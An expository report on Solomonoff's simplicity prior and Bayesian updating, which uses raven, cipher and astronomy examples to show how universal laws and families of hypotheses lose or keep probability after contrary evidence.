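# Simplicity-weighted priors and the revision of broad hypotheses after contrary evidence

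## What a simplicity prior is and what it means to resist evidence

A simplicity-weighted prior assigns lower starting probabilities to hypotheses with longer descriptions, typically halving the probability for each extra bit (binary digit). Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction from past observations. Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that philosophers still dispute what it achieves and that machine-learning researchers now regularly use it to help explain deep neural networks.

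A simplicity prior favours simpler hypotheses before any evidence arrives, and later evidence may count against one of them. For example, a learner might see 1,000 black ravens and then a white one. How much the learner should revise their beliefs depends partly on their initial beliefs and partly on what each hypothesis predicted, and these two factors are easy to confuse.

### Priors, likelihoods and the white raven

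Here, a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. Its prior is the learner's degree of belief in it before seeing the data, and its likelihood is the probability it assigned to the data observed. The learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which is the degree of belief after seeing the data, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

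The computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses ravens as an example in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007). Following Hutter, suppose a learner puts half of the starting probability on the law "all ravens are black" and spreads the other half evenly over every possible fraction of black ravens, from none to all. If the law is true, the probability of seeing 1,000 black ravens in a row is 1. Under the spread-out alternative, it is only 1/1,001, because most fractions make such a run very improbable. After seeing the run, the learner therefore gives the law a probability of 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 per cent.

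The learner then sees a white raven. The law gave this observation probability zero, so the law's posterior falls to zero and stays there. But the learner's forecast for the next raven barely changes, because the alternative already puts most of its probability on fractions of black ravens close to one. The probability that the next raven is black falls from 99.9999 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

Assigning half the prior probability to the law mattered because the even spread alone would have given the exact law a probability of zero, and no number of black ravens could have raised it. Hutter considers it an advantage of a simplicity-weighted prior that every computable hypothesis starts above zero, and a law as short as this one starts well above it.

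### Simplicity as the length of a program

To use such a prior one needs a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes one of them completely. The other is random, and nobody can describe it more briefly than by writing out its digits. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov made the idea exact by letting programs serve as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that outputs x on a fixed universal computer U, a machine that can run any program:

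$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A hypothesis that assigns probabilities by a computable rule also has a shortest program, so it too has a complexity, and its starting weight is

$$w(H) = 2^{-K(H)}$$

The Solomonoff prior gives each program for the universal computer a weight of $2^{-L}$, where L is the program's length in bits. This is the probability that the program appears at the start of the computer's input if coin flips determine each bit. A particular 10-bit program appears about once in a thousand tries, and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion. A shorter program is more likely because it leaves more of the input free, so more of the equally likely inputs of a given length begin with it.

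Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Sterkenburg doubts it, because the same class of predictors also arises from input that is not a run of fair coin flips, and the interpretation in terms of description length then no longer applies. He argues that these predictors are provably reliable because each gives at least some fixed share of weight to every computable hypothesis, and he finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

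No program can compute K in general. We can keep finding shorter descriptions, but we have no general way to know when we have found the shortest. K also depends on the choice of computer, so a hypothesis that is 20 bits simpler than another is simpler only relative to a particular computer. Switching computers changes all complexities by at most some constant, but the constant can be large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that any string, however complex, has a complexity of 1 on some universal computer. They set such computers aside as unnatural, but admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition.

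### Bayes' rule in bits

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For two hypotheses A and B and data D,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A|D)}{P(B|D)} = \log_2 \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log_2 \frac{P(D|A)}{P(D|B)}$$

The new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus the bits of evidence. An observation twice as probable under A as under B adds one bit in A's favour, whatever the old log-odds were. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, depicts the log-odds scale as a bar that extends infinitely in both directions. Under a simplicity-weighted prior, the old log-odds are the difference in complexity, $K(B) - K(A)$.

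Codebreakers in the Second World War calculated in this form. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, Turing (2015) imagines three intercepted messages, each with V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guesses a prior of about 1 in 5,000,000, or −22.3 bits, that the cipher has a rule putting them there. He builds this guess from the choices needed to state the rule: 1 in 500 that a cipher fixes two neighbouring letters at all, 1 in 15 that they stand in those two places, and 1 in 676 that the pair is VG. This looks much like a description length, since each further detail makes the rule longer to state and less probable.

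If the rule holds, every message must show VG. Otherwise a message shows it by chance once in 676 times, so each message that shows VG adds 9.4 bits to the log-odds, however low they start. Three such messages raise the log-odds from −22.3 to −12.9, then to −3.5, then to +5.9, which is Turing's answer of about 60 to 1 in favour.

That is true of any two fully specified hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that fix a probability for every possible observation. The bits of evidence depend only on what A and B predicted, not on the prior. The choice of universal computer can shift only the starting point.

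Suppose hypothesis A treats each symbol in a binary sequence as a fair coin flip, and hypothesis B is a program 20 bits longer than A that computes one particular sequence. If the symbols match B's predictions, each one is one bit of evidence against A, because B assigns it probability 1 and A assigns it probability 1/2. With A and B as the only candidates, belief in A changes as follows.

| Symbols seen | Log-odds for A, in bits | Probability of A |
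|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 99.9999% |
| 10 | +10 | 99.9% |
| 19 | +1 | 67% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 21 | −1 | 33% |
| 30 | −10 | 0.1% |

Bringing the simpler hypothesis down to even odds takes 20 bits of contrary evidence. Someone watching only the probabilities might call this learner stubborn for the first ten symbols, when the probability barely moves, and fickle around the twentieth, when it falls quickly. But the learner updated correctly throughout, and each symbol shifted the log odds by the same amount.

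### Two things "resistance" can mean

The learner in the table resists evidence only in the sense that its starting odds are high. A different learner might start at even odds but update less than the evidence warrants. The two can look alike from outside because both still hold the old belief after a run of contrary observations.

An urn problem can show people revising their beliefs too little even when the prior favours neither hypothesis. One urn holds 75 per cent red chips and 25 per cent blue, and another holds the reverse. A coin flip decides which urn a person draws from, so the prior odds are even, and the person puts each chip back before drawing again. If the person draws five red chips and two blue ones, each red chip favours the mostly red urn by 3 to 1 and each blue chip cancels one red. The three remaining red chips give odds of 27 to 1 for the mostly red urn, or a probability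 of 96 per cent. Someone who answers 75 per cent has moved only to 3 to 1, which uses one of those three chips, or a third of the evidence.

Psychologists have found this pattern in people and call it conservatism. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments in which people usually revised their estimates by less than Bayes' rule prescribes. The prior probabilities had no effect on the shortfall. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), which is much older than its online date, estimates as a first approximation that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

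Short steps are not a universal habit, however. An experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026) fits people's reported beliefs to an equation of the form

new log-odds = ρ × old log-odds + β × evidence

where a Bayesian would have both ρ and β equal to 1. This pulls apart how much of the old belief people keep and how much weight they give to a new signal. They kept too little of the old belief and gave informative signals too much weight, with a further addition when a signal agreed with what they already thought. So a claim that some learner resists evidence needs a measurement of the steps as well as of the final belief.

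A simplicity-weighted prior can explain why a hypothesis starts with high odds, but not why evidence changes those odds by only a small factor, so long as the competing hypotheses are fully specified. Many hypotheses of interest, however, leave something open. Rathmanner and Hutter call these partial. For example, "the coin lands heads between 50 and 75 per cent of the time" covers a set of complete hypotheses and has no likelihood of its own. To calculate one, the learner has to average the likelihoods of the set's members, weighted by how probable each member is, so the prior also affects how much the evidence changes the odds.

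Suppose "the coin is biased" covers two versions, one with 90 per cent heads and one with 10 per cent, and the alternative is a fair coin. A learner who weights the two versions equally learns nothing about bias from a single head, because their average probability of heads is 50 per cent, the same as the fair coin's. A learner who puts 99 per cent of the weight on the heads-heavy version counts the same head as 0.8 bits of evidence for bias. Neither learner has made a mistake. Likewise, when the rate of heads is unknown, a stronger prior about it slows every later change in the prediction, as a formula in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows.

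### Three senses of "broad", and a conjecture

People call hypotheses broad for at least three different reasons, and contrary evidence bears on each differently.

A universal law allows no exceptions. "All ravens are black" is broad because it covers every raven, which is also why one reliable sighting of a white raven refutes it.

A family of hypotheses is true if any one of its many specific versions is true. In Turing's cipher, for example, the hypothesis "some rule governs the letters in places 17 and 18" is true if the pair is always VG, if the cipher uses a new fixed pair each day, or if it picks from a short list of pairs. If a message from the next day has a different pair in those places, the first version is false, but the others could still be true.

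A permissive hypothesis allows more possible observations than its rivals do. "Each raven is equally likely to be black, grey, brown or white" allows for a white raven, but it gave each of the thousand black ones a probability of only 1/4, where the law gave 1. That is two bits of evidence against it per bird, or 2,000 bits in all. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, makes the general point that a hypothesis which spreads its probability over many possible data sets has less left for the one that occurs. MacKay calls the hypothesis with the narrower range of predictions the simple one, but simplicity in this sense is separate from description length. The four-colour hypothesis takes hardly more words to state than the law does, so a prior based on description length would barely penalise it. The penalty comes from the likelihood.

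This report tests the conjecture that a broad hypothesis survives counterevidence because simpler rivals carry comparable weight. The reasoning is that evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis only by raising that of an alternative that predicted the evidence better, so whether a belief survives depends on which alternatives are available and how many bits it takes to describe them.

Whether the conjecture is true may depend on whether the rival hypotheses are inside or outside the family. If one version within a family fails while others of similar weight still fit, the family may lose very little probability, because its versions compete with one another and not with the family. A simple rival outside the family takes probability from the family as a whole if it began with comparable weight and fits the new evidence better. A universal law such as "all ravens are black" has no version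 that survives the discovery of a white raven, since every version rules one out. Its probability may pass to a rule with listed exceptions, which takes more bits to state because it adds to the old law a description of the cases where that law fails.

A broad belief may also outlast contrary evidence simply because the hypothesis that would replace it was never considered. Turing called his own calculation to some extent fallacious because it assumed that either VG always occurs or the letters are completely random, when the possibilities are endless. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem in principle by giving weight to every computable hypothesis at the outset, but any learner we can actually build considers only some of them.

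## What the Solomonoff prior does when a universal law meets a counterexample

A white raven can refute "all ravens are black" only for a learner who initially gave the law some probability. As the earlier raven example showed, a uniform prior over the fraction of ravens that are black gives the law zero probability.

### The zero-prior problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated repeated observations as independent draws with an unknown rate of success, and took every rate from 0 to 1 to be equally likely at the start. Write 1 for a black raven and 0 for a raven of any other colour. Averaged over all rates, the probability of one particular sequence with s ones and f zeros is

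$$\frac{s!\,f!}{(s+f+1)!}$$

where s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s. Laplace's rule of succession follows from this formula: after s ones in n observations, the next one is a 1 with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, so the rule gave a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not rise the next day. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, he added at once that this was the figure for someone who knew nothing else about the sun.

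The rule makes good forecasts for the near future. After 1,000 black ravens, the probability that the next k ravens are all black is 1,001/(1,001 + k). This is about 99 per cent for the next ten ravens but only about 0.1 per cent for the next million, and it goes to zero as k grows without limit. Because the law covers every raven there will ever be, its probability under the rule is zero.

The philosopher Patrick Maher suggested that a finite population of ravens would solve the problem, but Hutter disagrees. If there are N ravens and the learner has seen n of them, all black, the probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). A learner who has seen a thousand out of a million gives the law a probability of only 0.1 per cent, whereas scientists come to believe such laws after seeing a tiny fraction of the cases.

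In *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?*, Li argues that Laplace's rule fails to confirm the law because the learner's doubt about the next raven shrinks too slowly. The probability of the law is the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to each new raven being black. A product of infinitely many numbers below 1 stays above zero only if the amounts by which they fall short of 1 have a finite sum. Under Laplace's rule these shortfalls are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so the law gets probability zero. Li proves that the same failure occurs for a family of rules developed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which includes Laplace's.

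The remedy described earlier puts half of the starting probability on the law itself, which lowers the chance of a non-black raven after n black ones from 1/(n + 2) to 1/(n + 2)². These chances are now 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and they add up to about 0.64. The probability that every raven is black is the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals exactly 1/2, the law's starting weight.

There is no obvious reason to give positive prior weight only to a rate of exactly 1. A fair coin has a rate of 1/2, a given face of a fair die has a rate of 1/6, and Rathmanner and Hutter think that even 1/π is a reasonable candidate. No prior can give positive weight to every number between 0 and 1, because there are uncountably many. But the numbers that a program can compute are countable, and giving each computable rate θ the weight $2^{-K(\theta)}$ makes every weight positive and keeps their total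 at most one. Any other positive weights with a total of at most one would also work, so this step does not depend on favoring simpler rates.

One could also consider only soft laws, such as "at least 99 per cent of ravens are black", instead of exact ones. After 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's own prior gives this claim a 99.996 per cent probability. Hutter finds this approach unattractive. A learner who gives every exact law a probability of zero is certain that every law has exceptions, which Rathmanner and Hutter call unreasonable.

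### The price of an exception

So far, ravens have been like balls from an urn. Hutter notes that ornithologists do not really sample ravens independently at random, and that the assumption is more than questionable for sunrises. The Solomonoff prior does without it. It gives a sequence x the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with x, leaving out those that only add unused bits to a shorter one:

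$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Let $1^n$ stand for n black ravens in a row. The predicted probability that the next raven is not black is

$$M(0\,|\,1^n) = \frac{M(1^n0)}{M(1^n)}$$

Hutter shows that this probability is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor that does not depend on n. The proof has two halves.

To see that the probability is at least this large, take any program p whose output begins with n ones. Put in front of it the shortest program for the number n, which takes K(n) bits, and a fixed set of instructions that runs p, copies its first n symbols, prints a zero and halts. The result prints n ones and then a zero. It is K(n) + c bits longer than p, where c is the length of the fixed instructions, so it has $2^{-K(n)-c}$ times the weight of p. Every program that contributes to the denominator $M(1^n)$ has a partner of this kind in the numerator.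 Therefore

$$M(0\,|\,1^n) \ge 2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-K(n)}$$

The probability that a zero follows n ones is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. The sequences 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on are each a run of ones that ends in a zero. No sequence can begin with two of these, so their probabilities under M add up to at most one and work like a probability distribution over the position of the first exception. A short program can approximate this distribution from below by running all programs in parallel and adding up the weights of those that print the right symbols. By a standard theorem, the distribution therefore gives a code for whole numbers in which n takes about $-\log_2 M(1^n0)$ bits. Since K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n, it can exceed this code length by at most a constant, so $M(1^n0)$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. The probability of a zero after n ones is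 $M(1^n0)$ divided by $M(1^n)$, and $M(1^n)$ never falls below the weight of the short program that prints ones forever, so the division changes only the constant.

An exception at position n therefore takes about K(n) extra bits to describe. A program for "all black except at this position" needs the program for the law, a few fixed instructions and a description of the position. The lower bound holds whatever the learner has seen before, so an exception never takes more than K(n) extra bits plus a constant. The upper bound is tight for a law as short as this one but is looser for longer laws, by a factor of four for each bit in the law's description.

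Hutter gives an upper limit for the price:

$$K(n) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n + \text{constant}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write n in binary, and the second is the number needed to mark where the digits end. For position 1,001, the total is 10.0 + 6.6 = 16.6 bits. If we ignore constants, a learner who has seen 1,000 black ravens gives the next one about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being another colour. Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 1,000, and the prior with half its weight on the law gives about 1 in a million.

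Some positions can be described in far fewer bits than their size suggests. The number $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, has 21 binary digits, but a program can compute it from the number 20, which takes about 8.5 bits by the same formula. Most numbers near a million take at least 20 bits, because there are too few short programs to cover them all. So an exception at position $2^{20}$ is at least a few thousand times as probable as one at a typical position nearby, again dropping constants.

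Hutter admits that assigning exceptions a higher probability at simple positions looks odd and suits prophets who predict doom on special dates, but he thinks it is not completely absurd. Programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, the number of cells in an early embryo goes through the powers of two, and simple numbers appear more often on the web. Nothing happens on most simple dates, but the probabilities of an exception add up to a finite total over all positions, so they cannot be large very often. An observer also seldom knows exactly how many ravens have come before, and averaging over the possible counts smooths out the peaks in probability.

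Because the doubts have a finite total, the law has a positive probability, which avoids the fault that Li found in Laplace's rule. Li shows that the law's probability then approaches 1 as the run of black ravens grows.

The Solomonoff prior makes an exception at a typical late position improbable mainly because so many positions have to share a total probability of at most one, and less because it explicitly favors short programs. Sterkenburg describes a representation theorem by which every mixture over this class of hypotheses with positive, computable weights is also a Solomonoff prior for some universal computer. Any two such priors agree on the probability of every sequence up to a constant factor, so under each of them the penalty for an exception at position n is K(n) bits, up to an additive constant.

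### Refutation, lingering doubt and black ravens that lower belief

The probability that the law is false differs from the probability that the next raven is white, since a white raven might turn up much later. In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study the former. The learner in their model sees four types of object: black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens, and objects that are neither black nor ravens, such as green apples. The law is the set of all sequences that contain no non-black raven, and its probability is the combined weight of all programs that never print one.

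A single non-black raven refutes the law here too, since no sequence that satisfies the law contains one. This is true however simple the law is and however many black ravens came before.

If the law is true and the observations come from some computable process, the law's probability approaches 1, but very slowly. After t observations, the remaining doubt (the probability that the law is false) is at least a constant times $2^{-m(t)}$, where m(t) is the smallest complexity of any number from t upwards. For example, a short program can follow the observed pattern up to position $10^{10^{100}}$ and then print a white raven, and no one will ever make enough observations to rule it out. There are always simple numbers further on, so m(t) grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, and the doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. Almost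 all of this doubt concerns remote exceptions, so it has little effect on forecasts for the next few birds.

Leike and Hutter's main result is that, under the Solomonoff prior, seeing a black raven sometimes lowers one's belief that all ravens are black. This violates a seemingly obvious principle, which they name after the philosopher Jean Nicod, that seeing a black raven should raise that belief. To explain how this happens, they sort all programs that fit the past observations into five classes, according to what each program prints next and whether it ever prints a non-black raven. The last column of the table gives approximate weights for an example.

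| Class | Next observation | Non-black raven at some point? | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | predicts it wrongly | no | 1/2 |
| B | predicts it wrongly | yes | 0 |
| C | predicts it correctly | no | 1/4 |
| D | predicts it correctly | yes | 1/4 |
| E | prints nothing more | no | 0 |

Before the observation, belief in the law is the share of classes A, C and E in the total. Afterwards only C and D remain, and belief in the law is C/(C + D). Subtracting one fraction from the other shows that belief rises exactly when

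$$BC > AD + DE$$

In the example, the learner gives half of the weight to a world that contains only things like green apples, a quarter to a world of nothing but black ravens, and a quarter to a world with one black raven followed by white ones for ever. The law holds in the first two worlds, so the learner believes it with a probability of 75 per cent. Then the first object turns out to be a black raven. The world of green apples is gone, the other two are equally likely, and belief in the law falls to about 50 per cent. (Leike and Hutter mix in a small amount of the ordinary Solomonoff prior, so that no computable hypothesis has a weight of zero. The result is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal computer, and belief still falls if the added share is 7 per cent or less.)

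The law in this model is also a family of specific hypotheses, one for each sequence in which every raven is black. The black raven lowered belief in the family by refuting the member with the most weight, but it did not count against the idea that ravens are black.

The effect does not depend on the odd choice of computer in this example. Suppose the learner has seen a long run of green apples and is almost certain of the law. If a black raven now appears, it rules out the program that predicted green apples forever. The remaining programs all break the pattern at this point, and at least a fixed share of their weight belongs to programs that go on to print a white raven. That share limits how strongly the learner can now believe the law. If the run was long enough, the learner's earlier belief was above that limit, so belief in the law falls.

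Without such surprises, the result depends on how one treats programs that run forever without printing anything more. These programs, class E, make the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. A program can stop printing at a position that is easy to define but takes many bits to write as a number, such as the first position after n whose description cannot be compressed. At such positions class E can weigh far more than class B. Its programs never print a white raven, so their weight counts toward the law until the next observation removes it. In Solomonoff's original version, belief in a true law therefore falls infinitely often along any computable sequence that obeys the law.

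One can also normalise the prior by rescaling its predictions at each step so that they add up to one. Class E then has no weight. Classes A and B both shrink in proportion to $2^{-K(t)}$, class C keeps at least a fixed weight, and class D goes to zero. From some point on, BC is therefore always larger than AD, and every observation along the sequence raises belief in the law. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) had asked whether the missing probability also caused the peaks of doubt at simple positions, and conjectured that it did not. Leike and Hutter's bounds for the normalised prior support this conjecture for computable sequences.

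These theorems have limits. If the learner records only ravens, the only possible surprise in a run of black ones is a white one. A white raven refutes the law outright, so the argument about the green apples does not apply. If the objects are sampled at random, the method of proof does not show whether belief rises or falls, which may depend on the universal computer and on which objects happen to be drawn.

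Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's principle is wrong and that Solomonoff's method is not at fault. They borrow an argument from the statistician I. J. Good, which needs no universal computer. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, so it gives 3.3 bits of evidence that a white raven exists. The example seems to refute the principle as a general rule.

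### After a white raven at position 1,001

Suppose the learner records only ravens and sees 1,000 black ones, then a white one, which rules out the law. To find what replaces it, we can give each remaining hypothesis a score in bits, equal to the length of its description beyond what the bare law needs plus the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the observations. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's share of the posterior. The figures below leave out all constants.

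"All ravens are black except number 1,001" and "The first 1,000 ravens are black and all later ones are white" both predicted every observation with certainty. Each must specify one position, which takes up to 16.6 bits by Hutter's formula, so the two hypotheses need about the same number of bits.

A hypothesis of a chance process with an unknown rate does not need to specify where the zero occurs, but it assigns the observations a low probability. By Laplace's formula, the probability of 1,000 ones followed by a zero is 1 in 1,001 × 1,002, or about 1 in a million, which is equivalent to 19.9 bits.

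With only these three candidates, the rule with one exception and the switch to white would each have a probability of about 48 per cent, and the chance process about 5 per cent. The probability that the next raven is black would be only 52 per cent. Hutter's simpler learner still gave 99.8 per cent after the same white raven. It treated all ravens as independent draws, so the order of the birds made no difference. A program can depend on order, so a white raven in last place might be the start of a new pattern.

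Every hypothesis that singles out this position needs the same 16.6 bits to do so, so those bits do not help the learner predict what comes next. A hypothesis in which white and black ravens alternate from here on would need only slightly more bits. For the next few birds, the learner is choosing among simple continuations almost as if the sequence had just begun.

The next observations quickly separate the candidates. The table shows each candidate's description length after the white raven at position 1,001 and after each of three continuations.

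| Hypothesis | White at 1,001 | Then 1,000 more black | Or a second white at 1,002 | Or black until a second white at 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ravens are black | refuted | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Black except number 1,001 | 16.6 | 16.6 | refuted | refuted |
| Black for 1,000, then white for ever | 16.6 | refuted | 16.6 | refuted |
| Chance process, unknown rate | 19.9 | 21.9 | 28.9 | 31.2 |

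If the next 1,000 ravens are black, the first rules out a switch to white. The other 999 gradually count against the chance process, which predicts a few more exceptions. After all 1,000, the code length under the chance process has risen by two bits, and the rule with one exception is favored by 5.3 bits, or about 40 to 1. Its advantage then grows by only about two bits each time the number of observations doubles, so a difference of ten bits in the constants could take a long time to overcome.

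Some rivals survive even this, such as "Every 1,001st raven is white", which also names a single number and so takes about 16.6 bits. It makes the same predictions as the one-exception rule for the next 1,000 birds, and the two first differ on bird 2,002.

If the second white raven comes straight after the first, the switch to white is more probable than the chance process by 12.3 bits, or about 5,000 to 1. A rule that returns to black after exactly two white ravens needs only a few more bits than the switch, so it remains a serious candidate until the next bird is observed.

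If a second white raven appears at an unrelated position such as 1,700, a rule that lists both exceptions needs 16.6 and 17.6 bits to name their positions, or 34.2 bits in total, while the chance process needs 31.2. The constants could reverse so small a difference, but a third white raven near position 2,000 would add almost 18 bits to the list and only about 10 to the chance process. A simplicity-weighted prior therefore allows a law one exception and perhaps a second, but as scattered exceptions accumulate, it soon favours the hypothesis that ravens are white at some low rate. Hutter likewise points out that when people construct a hypothesis to fit awkward data, whatever they copy from the data lengthens the hypothesis's description and so lowers its prior.

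When exceptions follow a pattern, a program for the pattern can replace the list of exceptions. Sterkenburg uses this in a proof about a sequence of ones in which a zero is inserted each time the predictor gives another one a probability above a half. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, it could also construct this sequence. Solomonoff's predictor learns every sequence that a program can construct, so it would eventually stop mispredicting this one. That contradicts how the sequence was built, so no program can approximate the predictions in this way. Because the predictor learns every such sequence, no computable schedule of white ravens can make it mispredict for ever. A learner that runs on a real computer can be made to do so, because an opponent can run the same program to work out when to show it a white raven.

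Some philosophers would question whether "black for 1,000, then white for ever" is more complicated than "all ravens are black". Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language with words of this kind, the hypothesis that the colour switches can be the shorter one. Which hypothesis is shorter therefore depends on the universal computer used to measure length. Hutter (2009) lists Goodman's puzzle among the problems that still need a full discussion.

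The law and the rule with one exception predicted each of the first 1,000 black ravens equally well, so those birds gave no evidence for one over the other, and the law led by 16.6 bits throughout. The white raven then eliminated the law and left its nearest variant, the rule with one exception, in place without transferring any of the law's support to it. This does not fit the conjecture that a broad hypothesis survives because simpler rivals carry comparable weight, since the universal law was eliminated and the surviving variant takes more bits to state.

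People who say "ravens are black" may mean something closer to the soft claim that at least 99 per cent of ravens are black. Under Laplace's prior, the white raven lowers the probability of that claim from 99.996 per cent to 99.95 per cent. The soft claim is a family of hypotheses, one for each rate from 99 to 100 per cent, and the white raven refutes only the hypothesis that the rate is exactly 100 per cent.

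## Broad theories that survive by changing their parts

Scientific theories often survive failed predictions because their supporters give up one version and move to another, much as the soft claim about ravens survived the white raven. How much probability a theory keeps depends on how much of its probability the failed version held and how well competing theories predicted the result.

### Versions inside a family and rivals outside it

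Suppose a family of hypotheses has three versions, which take 10, 11 and 12 bits to describe, and the only rival outside the family takes 12 bits. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so the three versions have relative weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the rival has a weight of 1. The family therefore starts with 7/8 of the total prior weight, or 87.5 per cent.

Suppose an observation refutes the 10-bit version, and the other hypotheses had all predicted it with certainty. Three units of weight remain inside the family and one outside, so the family's probability falls to 75 per cent. If another observation refutes the 11-bit version, it falls to 50 per cent. An outside rival one bit shorter would have twice the weight, so the family's probability would fall faster.

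| Versions still standing | Family's probability, 12-bit rival | Family's probability, 11-bit rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11 and 12 bits | 87.5% | 78% |
| 11 and 12 bits | 75% | 60% |
| 12 bits | 50% | 33% |

A broad family of hypotheses can better survive the refutation of its simplest version if it contains other versions of comparable simplicity. Without them, even a family with a high starting probability can quickly lose out to a comparably simple rival outside it. For example, a family with one version of 10 bits and another of 20 starts at 80 per cent against a 12-bit rival, but falls to 0.4 per cent if the 10-bit version is refuted. The conjecture that rivals of comparable weight help a broad hypothesis survive therefore holds only when those rivals are versions of the hypothesis itself.

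As with the biased coin, the evidence against a family depends on how its weight is spread over its versions. In the first example, the 10-bit version held four sevenths of the family's weight, so the family gave the observation a probability of 3/7, which is 1.2 bits of evidence against it. If the three versions had shared the same total weight equally, that probability would have been 2/3, which is only 0.6 bits against the family, and the family would have kept 82 per cent.

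### Which assumption is to blame

After discovering Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not quite follow Newton's theory of gravitation. But the theory predicts an orbit only when combined with an assumption about which bodies are pulling on the planet. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Gershman (2018) uses this case in *How to never be wrong* to introduce auxiliary hypotheses, the assumptions that connect a central theory to observations.

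The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can test hypotheses only as a group. A failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all our beliefs, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. A core theory is in this sense a family of versions, one for each set of auxiliary hypotheses that might accompany it.

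Bayes' rule offers a way to divide the blame for a failed prediction among the assumptions behind it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reworks an astronomical case he first analysed in 1979. Laplace believed he had derived the moon's observed acceleration from Newton's theory, and scientists celebrated this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in the mathematics, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the same observations, but scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment.

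Dorling asks whether this was dogmatism. He supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9. He gives an independent probability of 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter. He also estimates that rivals able to produce such an acceleration without a disturbance accounted for only 2 per cent of the probability the astronomer gave to all rival theories.

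An unknown disturbance would produce an acceleration of the right size and direction about one time in 20. This factor applies equally to every combination that could explain the result, so it cancels, and the table omits it.

| Newton's theory | Auxiliary hypothesis | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0% |
| true | false | 0.36 | 1 | 89.7% |
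| false | true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.3% |
| false | false | 0.04 | 1 | 10.0% |

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 90 to 89.7 per cent, while that of the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 60 to 0.3 per cent. This amounts to 0.04 bits of evidence against the theory and 9 bits against the auxiliary hypothesis.

The theory keeps most of its probability because its rivals could not explain the moon's acceleration either. Starting out more probable than the auxiliary matters little, as Dorling shows by reversing the numbers. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary falls to 0.067.

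With r as the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories able to explain the result without a disturbance, his formula is

$$\text{new odds on the theory} = \frac{\text{old odds on the theory}}{1 + r \times \text{odds on the auxiliary}}$$

If an astronomer is 99 per cent sure of the auxiliary and 90 per cent sure of the theory, the theory keeps a probability of 75 per cent when r is 1/50. When r is 1, so that every rival can explain the result, the theory falls to 8 per cent. Dorling thinks Marx was in something like the second position when he predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose, as one would expect under nearly every rival theory, and Marx could keep his theory only by adding an assumption he would have thought very improbable.

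A hypothesis can also keep predicting correctly without becoming more probable in the long run, if a rival predicts equally well. Suppose a learner watches a sequence of binary digits and considers two hypotheses equally likely. The first puts a 0 in every even place and a fair coin flip in every odd place, and the second does the reverse. Every digit turns out to be 0. Each 0 in an odd place halves the odds of the first hypothesis against the second, and each 0 in an even place doubles them again. The probability that every digit in an even place is 0 therefore alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, although no digit ever contradicts that claim.

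A third hypothesis, that every digit is 0, would break the deadlock. If it starts with a probability of only 1 in 1,000, then after 40 zeros the learner is 99.95 per cent sure that all the even digits are 0, because the new hypothesis implies that claim and predicts the data better than either of the original two.

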